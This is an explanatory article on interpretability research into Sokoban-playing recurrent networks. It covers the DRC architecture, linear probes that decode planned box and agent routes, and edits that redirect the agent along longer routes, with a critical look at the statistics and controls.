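# Redirecting Sokoban-playing neural networks by editing their internal plans

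## Sokoban, the network that plays it, and what counts as a plan

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse until every box stands on a target square. Computer scientists have long used it to test planning, because one careless push can make a level unsolvable many moves before the mistake becomes apparent. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) to play it by trial and error. The network solved nearly every standard level, and in several ways it behaved like a program that looks ahead, although it had no built-in look-ahead.

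Two teams have since examined the inside of such networks. Bush, Chung and colleagues, mainly at the University of Cambridge, wrote *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, mainly at FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, wrote *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Each team trained its own network, referred to here as the Cambridge agent and the FAR.AI agent. In both, the researchers found routes for the boxes in the network's internal state well before the moves happened. When they changed those routes during a game, the agent's moves often changed to match. How much this proves depends on what one means by a plan.

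### The game and its levels

A Sokoban board is a grid of walls and floor. On each turn the player moves one square up, down, left or right. If a box is on the square the player is moving into, it slides one square further in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player cannot pull boxes. Any box may go on any target.

Many pushes are irreversible because the player can't pull boxes. A position from which the level can't be solved is called a deadlock. To push a box to the right, the player has to stand on its left. If there is a wall on its left, the player can't stand there, so the box can only slide up and down along the wall. If there is no target along that wall, the level is deadlocked. A box in a corner can't move at all, which is also a deadlock unless the corner is a target. Two boxes side by side against a wall block each other from moving. Some deadlocks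 come from moves that look like progress. For example, pushing a box onto a target at the mouth of a corridor earns a reward, but it may also seal off another box further in.

Joseph Culberson, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means it is one of the hardest problems in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. Culberson's proof builds levels that imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with a finite tape. Such a level has a solution exactly when the machine accepts its input. A fast method for solving every Sokoban level could therefore be used to solve every problem in PSPACE quickly, and most computer scientists expect that no such method exists.

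That result is about levels of any size, but the levels in these experiments are small. Four boxes and a player on 64 squares allow at most about 38 million arrangements, which an ordinary search program can handle. Taufeeque and colleagues used A\*, a classical search algorithm, to find shortest solutions, and it took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level on one processor. Researchers want to explain how a network with no search program inside it can solve levels using a small, fixed amount of arithmetic per move.

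Both teams took their levels from Boxoban, a public collection of computer-generated puzzles. According to its documentation, *boxoban levels*, each level is a 10×10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outermost squares are always wall, leaving an 8×8 playable area. The largest set, called unfiltered, has 900,000 levels for training, 100,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

Guez and colleagues also made medium and hard sets. For the medium set, they trained a small DRC network, wiped its memory at every time step, and kept only newly generated levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts. For the hard set, they trained a full-sized DRC on easy and medium levels until it solved about 85%, then collected 3,332 medium levels that it failed ten times. This matters for interpreting later results because the "hard" levels were selected for being hard for networks closely related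 to the agents under study, and a person or A\* might not find them hard.

### Why planning was in doubt

Programs that plan usually have two identifiable parts: a model of the game, which predicts the position that a move leads to, and a search procedure, which uses the model to try out lines of play before committing to one. DeepMind's MuZero, a well-known example, learns its model from experience and then runs Monte Carlo tree search on it, a hand-written algorithm that explores a branching tree of possible continuations and favours the promising ones. MuZero clearly plans, because its designers wrote the planning procedure.

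DRC has neither part. Its training is model-free, which means that reward alone shapes the network, with no built-in simulator and no built-in search. At each time step the network outputs a probability for every move and an estimate $v$ of the total reward still to come. Training then compares that estimate with $g_t$, a measure of the reward that followed, and shifts the network's weights $\theta$ in the direction

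$$(g_t - v)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t)$ is the probability that the network had given to the move it made. If things went better than estimated, that move becomes more likely in similar situations, and if they went worse, less likely. Nothing in the formula mentions future positions, routes or alternatives. If the network plans, it does so because planning turned out to pay.

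In 2019, Guez and colleagues argued from DRC's behaviour that it plans. They said a planner should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from relatively little data, and benefit from extra time to think, and DRC did all three. It solved 99% of unfiltered test levels, compared with 84% for a rival network in the same framework that had a built-in module for imagining future play. It also solved more medium levels when made to wait a few steps before its first move. The researchers knew that many definitions of planning would exclude such a network because it lacks an explicit model. In response, they asked whether it would be right to deny that a network plans if it imitated a planning program almost perfectly.

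Bush and colleagues accept that DRC agents behave as if they plan, and add that these agents beat MuZero at Sokoban, but they don't accept this behaviour as proof of planning. A large set of learned rules of thumb might produce the same play, at least in the games tried so far. Telling whether the network plans or follows such rules requires looking at its internal mechanism.

### From board to move

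Both teams focused on DRC(3,3). The first 3 is the number of recurrent layers, and the second is how many times the network runs through them for each move.

An encoder turns the board into 32 grids of numbers, each the size of the board. It does this by convolution, which slides one small set of weights across the board and computes a weighted sum of what lies on and around each square. The grids go to all three recurrent layers. Each layer is a ConvLSTM, a variant of the LSTM (long short-term memory), which is a standard network component with a memory that it updates step by step. A ConvLSTM also uses convolutions for these updates, so its memory keeps the shape of the board.

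That memory has two parts per layer, a hidden state and a cell state, each with 32 channels. A channel is a grid with one number for every board square, so each square has 64 numbers per layer and 192 across all three layers. This layout is much of the reason DRC is convenient to study, because the network tends to store information about a square at that square or, in some channels, a square or two to the side.

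A tick is one pass through all three layers. DRC(3,3) runs three ticks per move, using the same weights for each, so it performs nine layer computations in sequence before each move. The memory carries over from the last tick of one move to the first tick of the next. Within a tick, each layer passes its hidden state up to the next layer, and the top layer's hidden state feeds into the bottom layer at the following tick.

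The recurrent convolutions cover only 3×3 squares, so a single layer computation can carry information only to neighbouring squares. To move information across the board faster, the network also takes the average and maximum of each channel over the whole board, mixes them with learned weights, and feeds the result back in at the next tick. When Guez and colleagues removed this pooling, the network learned more slowly at first but ended up equally good.

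After the third tick, the network flattens the top layer's hidden state into one long list of numbers. In the Cambridge agent, this list also includes the encoded board. The network passes the list through a layer of 256 units, then outputs a score for each possible move and the estimate of future reward. Because of the flattening, this last stage works on only one board size, while the recurrent layers could in principle run on a board of any size.

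Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, give the arithmetic inside a layer for the FAR.AI agent. Leaving out pooling and a marker for the board's edge, each layer starts with four weighted sums of the same inputs, one for each gate $q \in \{i, j, f, o\}$:

$$z_q = W_q^{e} * e + W_q^{\text{below}} * h_{\text{below}} + W_q^{\text{old}} * h_{\text{old}} + b_q$$

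Here $e$ is the encoded board, $h_{\text{below}}$ is the hidden state of the layer beneath, $h_{\text{old}}$ is the layer's own hidden state from the previous tick, $b_q$ is a constant, and $*$ stands for convolution. For the bottom layer, the top layer's hidden state from the previous tick takes the place of $h_{\text{below}}$. The gates and the new memory are then

$$i = \tanh(z_i), \quad j = \sigma(z_j), \quad f = \sigma(z_f), \quad o = \tanh(z_o)$$

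$$c_{\text{new}} = f \odot c_{\text{old}} + i \odot j, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = o \odot \tanh(c_{\text{new}})$$

The function $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\tanh$ squashes it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two grids entry by entry.

The term $i$ is the proposed new content for each square, which can be positive or negative, and $j$ sets how much of it enters the cell state. The forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept. The output gate $o$ sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state, which other layers receive. In the 2019 version of the network, $o$ ranges from 0 to 1, but in the FAR.AI agent it can also be negative, which flips the sign of what passes through.

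The gates differ greatly in importance. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced one component at a time with its average value, at the first tick of every move, and counted solved levels. Replacing the forget gate reduced the FAR.AI agent's performance by only 2.66%, while replacing the cell state reduced it by 21.28%. When $i$, $j$, $o$ or the hidden state was replaced, the agent solved no levels. Most of what the agent carries from one move to the next therefore travels through the hidden state, via the weights $W^{\text{old}}$.

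### Two agents

The two agents share this design, the 900,000 unfiltered training levels and most of the reward scheme, but they differ in most other respects. The shared rewards are 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, minus 1 for pushing it off, and 10 for finishing the level.

| | Cambridge agent | FAR.AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 8×8×7 symbolic grid | 10×10 colour image, one pixel per square |
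| Training | 250 million steps | 2.003 billion steps |
| Cost of each step | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Actions | four directions, or stand still | four directions only |
| Unfiltered test levels solved | 97.3% | 99.3% |

The Cambridge agent's input has seven layers, one for each kind of square: wall, floor, box, player, empty target, box on a target, and player on a target. The FAR.AI agent has to learn to tell these apart by colour, which is fairly easy because each kind has its own.

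The FAR.AI agent's penalty per step is ten times the Cambridge agent's. Over a typical unfiltered level of about 30 moves, the FAR.AI agent loses 3 points and the Cambridge agent loses 0.3, out of the 14 points a perfect game earns before penalties. The FAR.AI agent also has no action for waiting.

The FAR.AI agent has 1.29 million parameters, or adjustable weights. The 2019 paper lists about 2 million for the same design, but after writing to its authors, the FAR.AI team attributed some of the published counts to typographical errors. The agent solves 76.6% of the medium validation levels, a more informative score than its result on the unfiltered test levels. After 100 million training steps, it already solved 95.4% of the unfiltered levels but only 47.9% of the medium ones, so most of the visible gain from the remaining 1.9 billion steps came on the harder puzzles. Taufeeque and colleagues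 also trained a ResNet, a deep network with no memory between moves and more than twice as many parameters. It solved 97.9% of the unfiltered levels but only 59.4% of the medium ones, so a high unfiltered score is weak evidence of what memory contributes.

### Plans, search and planning

Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan simply as a sequence of future actions. That is a thin notion, since anything that is going to act has future actions. The substance is in their second definition, of a *causally represented* plan. Let $z_t$ be the network's state at time $t$, let $s_k$ be a possible board position at a later time $k$, and let $m$ be some simple model such as a linear classifier. The network causally represents its plan if two conditions hold:

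1. The model can read the later action off the present state, so that $a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k)$ on average.
2. When an experimenter alters $z_t$ so that $m$ reads out a different plan, the agent's actions change to fit the new reading.

The position $s_k$ is there because the stored plan can be like arrows painted on the warehouse floor, which give a box's next push only once one knows where the box is. It need not be a list like "left, left, up".

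Search requires more than a causally represented plan. The FAR.AI team defines a search algorithm as one that generates several complete or incomplete plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. A network could satisfy both conditions for a causally represented plan without searching. For example, it might build a single route by rule of thumb and fix it where it runs into a wall, without ever comparing it with other routes.

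Bush and colleagues ask a slightly different question, whether the agent is *planning*. They require that the agent form plans, that it evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and that the plans influence what it does. This follows the usual definition in reinforcement learning, except that the agent doesn't need an explicit model to predict consequences. The first and third requirements correspond roughly to the two FAR.AI conditions. The second is additional and the hardest to check, because evaluation leaves no obvious mark in a grid of numbers. Bush and colleagues accept as evidence that the agent abandons or improves a bad route before acting on it. That is reasonable evidence, though a network that repaired routes mechanically might look much the same.

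### Probes and edits

A linear probe, a very simple classifier trained on recordings of the network's state, can test whether a plan is readable from the network. The experimenter lets the agent play thousands of levels, saves the network's numbers at every square, and then labels each square with what happened there, for instance that the next box to leave it went left. The probe gives each possible answer $k$ a score $l_k = w_k \cdot g$, where $g$ is the list of numbers at the square and $w_k$ is a list of learned weights, and the highest score wins. For the Cambridge agent, $g$ has 32 entries and there are five answers (four directions and "never"), so the smallest probe has 160 weights. The probe has to be this simple because a powerful classifier might solve the level by itself, and we would then learn nothing about the network from its success. Bush and colleagues also trained the same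 kind of probe on the raw board and measured how much better it did on the network's state. Even a clear improvement shows only that the information is present, since it could be a by-product that has no effect on the moves.

An edit tests for that effect. The experimenter changes the state while the agent is playing, lets the network run on, and watches what the agent does. In the Cambridge version, the experimenter adds the probe's own weights to the numbers at a chosen square, $g' = g + w_k$. The score for answer $k$ then becomes $w_k \cdot (g + w_k) = l_k + \lVert w_k \rVert^2$, so it always rises. If the box now goes the way that $k$ indicates, the stored direction has a causal role. In later work the FAR.AI team could skip the probe, because it found single channels that hold the directions, but the reasoning is the same. Choosing the strength of an edit takes judgement. A weak edit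 disappears in the network's own updates, while a very strong one produces a state unlike anything in training, which may itself make the agent behave oddly. Bush and colleagues therefore repeated their edits with random vectors of similar length, to separate the effect of a particular direction from the effect of any disturbance.

Failed edits are harder to interpret than successful ones because the network holds related information at many squares and in all three layers. An edit at one square leaves the rest of the old route in place. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that some of their own edits failed because they left the agent with a contradictory mix of the old plan and the new one.

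## Reading the network's planned routes with linear probes

Researchers can only use a linear probe to test for features they have already thought of. Bush and colleagues started from the fact that what happens to a Sokoban square in one move depends only on nearby squares. Since a DRC network's memory has the shape of the board, they guessed that the Cambridge agent would represent its plan as facts about individual squares, and they picked two such facts to probe for.

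The agent approach direction is the way the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square. The box push direction is the way a box will go when the agent next pushes one off the square. Each has five possible values: UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT and NEVER. NEVER means that the agent won't step onto that square again, or won't push a box off it again, before the game ends. (One sentence in the paper assigns LEFT to a square that the agent enters from the left, which would be a move to the right, but elsewhere the paper calls these classes movement directions.)

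### A board labelled square by square

Take a walled room of nine squares, with A, B and C in the top row, D, E and F in the middle, and G, H and I at the bottom. The player stands on D, a box stands on E, and C is the target. Four moves solve the level. The player steps right onto E, which pushes the box to F, then walks down to H and right to I, and finally steps up onto F, which pushes the box onto C. At the start of the game the labels are:

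| Square | What is there | Agent approach | Box push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, G | empty floor | NEVER | NEVER |
| C | target | NEVER | NEVER |
| D | player | NEVER | NEVER |
| E | box | RIGHT | RIGHT |
| F | empty floor | UP | UP |
| H | empty floor | DOWN | NEVER |
| I | empty floor | RIGHT | NEVER |

F has a box label although no box is there yet, because the labels describe the future. C has no box label because the box that arrives there stays. After the first move, E's labels change to NEVER in both columns, and all other labels stay the same.

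The labels record what this agent went on to do, so a probe's score measures how well it predicts the agent's actions, including blunders, and not whether it finds a good solution.

The two columns agree on E and F, as they must, because a box leaves a square only when the player steps onto that square moving the same way. The direction in which the player then *leaves* the square need not match the box's. On E, the box goes right and the player then goes down. Bush and colleagues also trained probes for the reversed pair, the direction in which the agent leaves a square and the direction in which a box arrives. Single-square probes predicted the agent's exit direction moderately less well than its approach direction, and the box's arrival direction slightly less well than its departure direction. Probes for a simpler pair of labels, which record only whether the agent will use the square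 again, did only slightly better than probes for the full directions, so the agent evidently stores which way things will move as well as where.

### How well the Cambridge probes read the labels

The probes were trained on the cell state after the third tick of each move, with separate probes for each of the three layers. A 1x1 probe has 160 weights and takes input from a single square. A 3x3 probe also takes input from the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 weights. The training data came from 3,000 games on unfiltered training levels (106,600 time steps), and the test data came from 1,000 games on unfiltered validation levels (25,700 time steps). Each time step has 64 labelled squares, so the training set contains nearly seven million examples, and a probe with 160 weights has little chance of memorising it. The team trained every probe five times from different random starting weights.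 Baseline probes of the same form received only the raw board.

Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because most squares are NEVER. Working back from the published figures, NEVER is the right answer for roughly nine squares in ten for boxes and eight in ten for the agent. Bush and colleagues used F1 instead. For each class, precision $P$ is the share of the probe's answers of that class that are correct, recall $R$ is the share of the squares truly in that class that the probe finds, and

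$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Macro F1 is the plain average over the five classes. A probe that always answered NEVER for boxes would be about 90% accurate but would have a macro F1 of only about 0.19. The 1x1 probes had these F1 scores:

| Class | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent approach** | | | | |
| NEVER | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| UP | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0 |
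| DOWN | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |
| LEFT | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0 |
| RIGHT | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| **Box push** | | | | |
| NEVER | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| UP | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0 |
| DOWN | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0 |
| LEFT | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0 |
| RIGHT | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.31 |

The standard deviation over the five training runs is below 0.001 for every entry. It measures only the variation from training the probes, since all of them were applied to the same agent.

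The zeros have a simple explanation. A 1x1 baseline probe knows only which of seven kinds of square it is looking at, so it has at most seven different inputs and must give the same answer for every square of one kind. It apparently settled on RIGHT for squares with a box and NEVER for the rest. Its precision for RIGHT is 27% for both concepts, to four decimal places the same number, which is what one would expect if it answers RIGHT exactly where a box stands, because the two labels always agree there. (This also supports reading the agent's labels as directions of travel.)

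Beating such a weak baseline proves little. The 3x3 baseline is a harder test because it can detect, for example, a wall that stops a box from moving left. Its F1 is about 0.40 to 0.42 for the four box directions and about 0.33 to 0.35 for the agent directions. The 1x1 probes on the agent's cell state roughly double those scores while reading only one square. A weighted sum of 32 numbers can thus recover much of what the agent has computed about its future moves.

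Linear probes read box routes most accurately from the second layer, but all three layers contain them. Bush and colleagues suspect that the agent refines the same plan from layer to layer. The probe scores alone don't establish this, since the probes read box routes less accurately from the third layer than from the second.

### A map of arrows and not a list of moves

The agent mostly stores each square's part of the plan at that square. If it spread the plan for one square over the neighbouring squares, a probe that reads all nine should do much better than a probe that reads one. In the second layer, averaging the published class scores gives a macro F1 for box directions of 0.935 with 1x1 probes and 0.947 with 3x3 probes. On the raw board, the same enlargement raises the score from 0.25 to 0.52, because neighbouring squares contain information that the single square lacks. Probes that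 read 5x5 and 7x7 patches gave the same pattern.

"Mostly" is needed because 3x3 probes raise the box score in the other two layers from about 0.87 to 0.94. A 1x1 probe would miss any channel that stores its information one square to the side.

A Sokoban-playing network might store its plan as a list of moves, such as "right, down, right, up". Bush and colleagues tested this idea by training probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. Because such a list isn't tied to any particular square, each probe received a layer's whole cell state of 2,048 numbers and had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as a 1x1 probe. These probes predicted actions only slightly better than probes trained on the raw board. Bush and colleagues concluded that the agent doesn't plan by storing a sequence of moves and then carrying it out. They attribute the small advantage over the baseline to the arrows,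 which contain some information about the coming moves but don't show which of several routes the agent will follow first.

This result only rules out a list that a linear probe can read. The network could still store one in a nonlinear form, but the arrows are much easier to read, and the data can be explained without a second copy of the plan.

A map of arrows also leaves out information. In the nine-square room, the box arrows on E and F are enough to get the box to its target. With four boxes, the box arrows don't show which box goes first or how the player walks from one box to the next. Each label also covers only the next push off its square, so if two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the second crossing is missing. Taufeeque and colleagues point out the first two gaps in their own box probe, and they trained two more probes to look for some of the missing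 information. The probe for the box that the agent will move next reached an F1 of 74.2%, and the probe for the next target to receive a box reached 54.3%.

### The FAR.AI probes

The FAR.AI team trained its probes on hard Boxoban levels and left out the first five steps of every game, when the plan is still forming. For each square, a probe received all 192 numbers that the three layers hold there. A penalty on large weights during training tends to push unneeded weights to zero. The box-direction probe reached an F1 of 86.4% and the agent-direction probe 72.3%.

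These scores are not a sound basis for ranking the two agents. The FAR.AI levels are harder, and Taufeeque and colleagues computed F1 from one pooled count over all classes, while the Cambridge team averaged the F1 scores of the five classes. The agent probes also predict different things. The FAR.AI labels record the direction in which the agent leaves a square, and the Cambridge labels record the direction in which it arrives, although Taufeeque and colleagues describe the labels as the same. In the nine-square room, the FAR.AI label for E would be DOWN, while the Cambridge label is RIGHT. Exit directions were harder to read than entry directions in the Cambridge agent, so this choice may account for part of the FAR.AI agent probe's lower score.

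FAR.AI found that the box-direction probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. A typical unfiltered game is shorter than 50 steps, so these moves come near the end of long games. This percentage counts only moves that took place, so predicting a push that never happened would lower the probe's F1 score but not the percentage.

The Cambridge team measured its probes' F1 scores on ordinary unfiltered levels, not on simple toy levels as Taufeeque and colleagues say. It used toy levels for its edits and most of its illustrations. The fair comparison is therefore between unfiltered and hard levels. The FAR.AI result is a useful addition because routes on hard levels more often depend on pushes that look wrong at first.

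### Watching a route form

Because a 1x1 probe works on any square, one can run it over the whole board and draw an arrow wherever its output isn't NEVER. Bush and colleagues did this at every tick. The arrows usually form paths from particular boxes to particular targets, and early in a game they often make up a complete solution.

The decoded routes also contain mistakes. The agent's own route has far more of them than the box routes, mainly on stretches where the agent walks without pushing anything. Usually a few arrows are wrong in a path whose general shape is right, and later steps almost always correct them. Bush and colleagues infer that the agent works out the box routes first and fits its own walking around them. The higher F1 scores for boxes are consistent with that, but walking routes may also be harder to predict because there are often several equally short ways to cross an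 open floor.

Nearly everything known about how the Cambridge agent's arrows develop comes from selected examples, mostly on levels the experimenters built by hand to make the routes easy to see. The paper shows five examples of each pattern and doesn't report how often each occurs in ordinary play.

Some routes grow forward from a box, a square or so at a time. Others begin at a target and grow backward. In one level, arrows spread back from the lower-right target over the first five ticks until they reach a box. In another, a path that starts at the bottom-right box meets a path that has grown back from the top-right target. Several routes can lengthen during the same tick, for example from two targets at once. A standard search program extends one position at a time, but a convolution applies the same weights to every square simultaneously, so parallel growth costs the network nothing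 extra. (The FAR.AI team later found weights in its own agent that lengthen routes in both directions.)

Other examples show a route disappearing. In one level, the first arrows take the upper-left box along the shortest route, down into a corridor and on to the central target. This route can't work because once the box is in the corridor's entrance, the player can't get to its left side to push it along, or reach another box and target at the lower left. Within six ticks, a longer route that avoids the corridor has replaced it. In a second level, the first route requires pushing a box at the mouth of a corridor upward, but the player can't get underneath it. A detour replaces that route too.

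Boxes can also compete for a target. During the first three ticks in one level, the arrows lead both the upper-left and the lower-left box to the leftmost target, which is the only one the upper-left box can reach. Over the fourth and fifth ticks, the arrows for the lower-left box switch to one of the targets at the top right. This is a better sign of evaluation than the corridor examples, because the lower-left box's first route is a problem only because the other box needs the same target.

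### Boards unlike the training levels

Bush and colleagues also tested the agent on boards unlike those in training, which always had a player and four boxes. On some boards they removed the player, so no box could move. Arrows still formed and connected boxes to targets, but on some of these boards they faded after many time steps and left an empty map. The researchers have no explanation for this. On boards with five or six boxes, routes formed for the extra boxes too. These examples count against the idea that the agent recalls whole solutions from similar boards. They fit better with a procedure that starts from any box or target on the board.

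In another set of levels, the experimenters let the agent form a route for a box, then blocked that route with a wall after the first step. In all five published cases, a new route appeared over the following steps. In one case, the original route would have taken the box straight down to the central target, and the new one took it right, down, left and then up.

In the reverse experiment, removing a wall opened a shorter route. The arrows switched to it in three of the five published cases and stayed on the longer route in the other two. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the agent somehow marks a route as complete and then stops working on it. A simpler possibility is that the network repairs broken routes without comparing alternatives. Adding a wall breaks the existing route and forces a change, but removing one leaves a route that still works, so such a network would usually keep it.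 This doesn't easily explain the three switches, unless the newly opened squares happened to let a stronger route grow and displace the old one. Ten examples are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Bush and colleagues trained the probes only on states from the end of the third tick but also applied them to earlier ticks to make the tick-by-tick pictures, so an arrow that appears and then disappears may sometimes mean that the probe misread the network. Their descriptions also go well beyond what they observed. They write that the agent "realizes" that a corridor is blocked, but they saw only one set of arrows followed by another. In the slides for their conference talk, they state outright that the agent performs "a search-based planning procedure", while in the paper they call much of the same evidence suggestive, which is the safer wording. The examples do establish that arrows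 for an unworkable route can appear and then be replaced by arrows for a workable one before the agent moves the box. A probe that merely matched common box positions to common pushes would not be expected to produce that sequence. A more systematic measurement is consistent with these examples, since the arrows become more accurate, averaged over 1,000 games, when the agent has extra time before its first move.

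### Why a readable plan may not be the plan in use

The arrows could still be a by-product of estimating future reward, with no role in choosing DRC's moves. Each step reduces the total reward, so a good estimate depends on how many steps remain, which a predicted route would help determine. A network could pick its moves by some unknown set of rules and forecast its route only for this estimate. The forecast would still match the agent's later behaviour, improve as the game went on and change when a wall blocked the way. A probe would find it as easily as a forecast that determined the moves.

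There is some evidence that the network's state contains the information for such an estimate. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a linear probe on the whole board's state could reproduce the FAR.AI agent's reward estimate almost perfectly, and they think the probe was probably in effect counting the squares the agent was going to step on.

The FAR.AI agent's agent-direction probe reads the player's future path fairly well, with an F1 of 72.3%, but when the researchers used it to edit that path, the agent's moves seldom changed to match. Edits made with the box-direction probe, which has an F1 of 86.4%, worked far more often. This difference in success is much larger than one would expect from the F1 scores.

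## Sending the agent or a box along a longer route

Bush and colleagues tested whether the Cambridge agent acts on the arrows by changing some of them during play and recording which route the agent took. They built levels with two solutions that differ mainly in length. Without edits, the agent takes the shorter route. The researchers tried to make it take the longer one and still finish the level.

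The experiments used two sets of 200 levels. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, all the boxes and targets are in one region of the board, and the player can walk there by a short or a long route. In the Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes start next to targets, and the player can push the fourth to a target by a short or a long route.

Each set contains 200 levels, made by rotating and mirroring 25 handmade designs into eight orientations each. Rotating a design changes the direction of the long path's first step, so its versions cover all four directions. But the eight versions share the same walls and two routes, so the levels are less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

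### The edit, square by square

The edit takes a 1x1 probe's weights for the desired class and adds them to the cell state at a square, $g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$. The weights come from the agent-approach probe in Agent-Shortcut levels and from the box-push probe in Box-Shortcut levels.

Bush and colleagues added the NEVER vector to each square of the short route at every time step of the game. They also added a direction vector to the square where the long route begins, until the player had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. For the agent, this is the first square of the long path, and the vector is for the direction in which the player would step onto it. For the box, it is the box's starting square, and the vector is for the direction in which the box would leave. In each run, they edited only one of the three layers.

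A simplified layout (not one of the published levels) shows how little of the long route the edit covers. The player starts at P, and the boxes and targets are to the right of J. Squares marked # are walls.

```
P  a  b  J  →  boxes and targets
c  #  #  h
d  e  f  g
```

The short path to J takes three moves, through a and b. The long path takes seven, down through c and d, right through e and f to g, and up through h. The arrows below show how the player will next enter each square:

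| Square | Plan before the edit | What the experimenter adds | Plan needed for the long way |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | RIGHT | NEVER vector, at every step | NEVER |
| c | NEVER | DOWN vector, until the player steps on c | DOWN |
| d | NEVER | nothing | DOWN |
| e, f, g | NEVER | nothing | RIGHT |
| h | NEVER | nothing | UP |
| J | RIGHT | nothing | UP |

The experimenter changes only three squares, so any arrows for the longer route that also appear on d, e, f, g, h and J come from the network's own computation.

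In one published Agent-Shortcut level, the long path begins with a step down. Without the edit, the arrows followed the short path after four time steps. When the researchers added the NEVER vector along the short path and the DOWN vector at the first square of the long one, the arrows followed the long path after four steps, and the agent took it. In a published Box-Shortcut level, they added the NEVER vector along the box's short route and the RIGHT vector at its starting square. The box arrows then followed the longer route, and the agent pushed the box along it.

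Adding a vector doesn't guarantee that the probe will give the new answer. At square a, the NEVER score has to overtake the RIGHT score. If $l_N$ and $l_R$ are the two scores before the edit, the reading changes from RIGHT to NEVER only when

$$\lVert w_N \rVert^2 - w_R \cdot w_N > l_R - l_N.$$

The left side is the same at every square, but the right side depends on how strongly the network already represents RIGHT there. The same edit can therefore erase a weak arrow and leave a strong one. The network keeps updating the square after the edit, and at every tick it still receives the true board, where the short route is open, which is a good reason to repeat the edit at every step. But repetition makes the real size of the disturbance hard to know, because the cell state carries over between steps. If half of each addition survived until the next step, for example, the additions would build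 up to twice the original vector.

### How often the agent took the long way

Bush and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the whole level by the long way. An edit that merely confused the agent, or sent it the long way and then into a deadlock, counted as a failure. They repeated the experiment with five separately trained probes and with five random ones, whose vectors had about the same length. The table gives the percentage of successes, averaged over five probes, with one standard deviation:

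| Edited layer | Agent, trained vectors | Agent, random vectors | Box, trained vectors | Box, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

With trained vectors, the agent took the longer path in at least nine levels out of ten, whichever layer the researchers edited. Rerouting a box was harder and worked better in the higher layers, even though the 1x1 probes read box directions best from the second layer. One plausible reason is that the third layer's output goes straight to the part of the network that chooses the move, while a change in the first layer might be overridden by the next two layers, which still contain the old route. The success rates alone can't confirm this. They also don't separate failures in which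 the box took the short route from those in which the agent didn't solve the level.

As with the probe scores, the small deviations for the trained vectors reflect only differences between probes trained on the same agent. (The 98.8% with no deviation is slightly odd. On 200 levels, every probe's success rate is a multiple of 0.5%, so five identical rates can't average 98.8%. They could if each probe had succeeded on 158 of 160 levels, but the paper gives no such number. The discrepancy is too small to affect the argument.)

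### What the random vectors show

In the agent levels, the success rate varies enormously between random probes. For the third layer, the five probes have an average of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9. Success rates can't be negative, and the largest of five non-negative numbers is at least the sum of their squares divided by their sum. At least one random probe must therefore have sent the agent along the long path in at least about 69% of the levels. The corresponding minimum is about 59% for the first layer and 66% for the second. Other random probes must have had very little effect.

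The way the random probes were used helps explain this. Each one replaces the NEVER vector with a single random vector, which the experimenters add all along the short route in every level. If that vector happens to interfere with the arrows there, it will do so in most of the 200 levels, leaving the long route as the only other way to the boxes. So the random vectors amount to five draws, however many levels each was tried on, and a few lucky or unlucky draws can change the average a great deal.

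The comparison still favours the trained vectors, but less strongly than the gap between 98.8% and 27.8% suggests. A trained vector that was no better than a random one would still have a one-in-six chance of beating five random ones. It would be much less likely to do so in all three layers, and the trained vectors have far higher averages in every layer. But the published averages and deviations don't show whether any single random probe came close to the trained ones. Testing a few hundred random vectors would have settled that question. Another useful control would have been to add the trained vectors for the wrong answers to the same squares, to see whether the NEVER vector does something that, say, the LEFT vector doesn't.

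In the third layer, the box levels give stronger evidence that the probe's particular directions matter than the near-perfect result for walking does. The trained vectors succeeded 80.6% of the time, while none of the random probes can have succeeded in more than about 15% of the levels, given their average and deviation. Sending a box the long way takes a series of pushes from the correct sides, which a random disturbance rarely produces. In the first layer, the trained box vectors succeeded 56.2% of the time, but the best random probe may have done about as well.

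### Changing the strength and the squares

The main experiment used the probe weights at their original size. Bush and colleagues then scaled them by a range of strengths $\alpha$, making the edit $g' = g + \alpha w_k$. The success rate fell when $\alpha$ was too low or too high.

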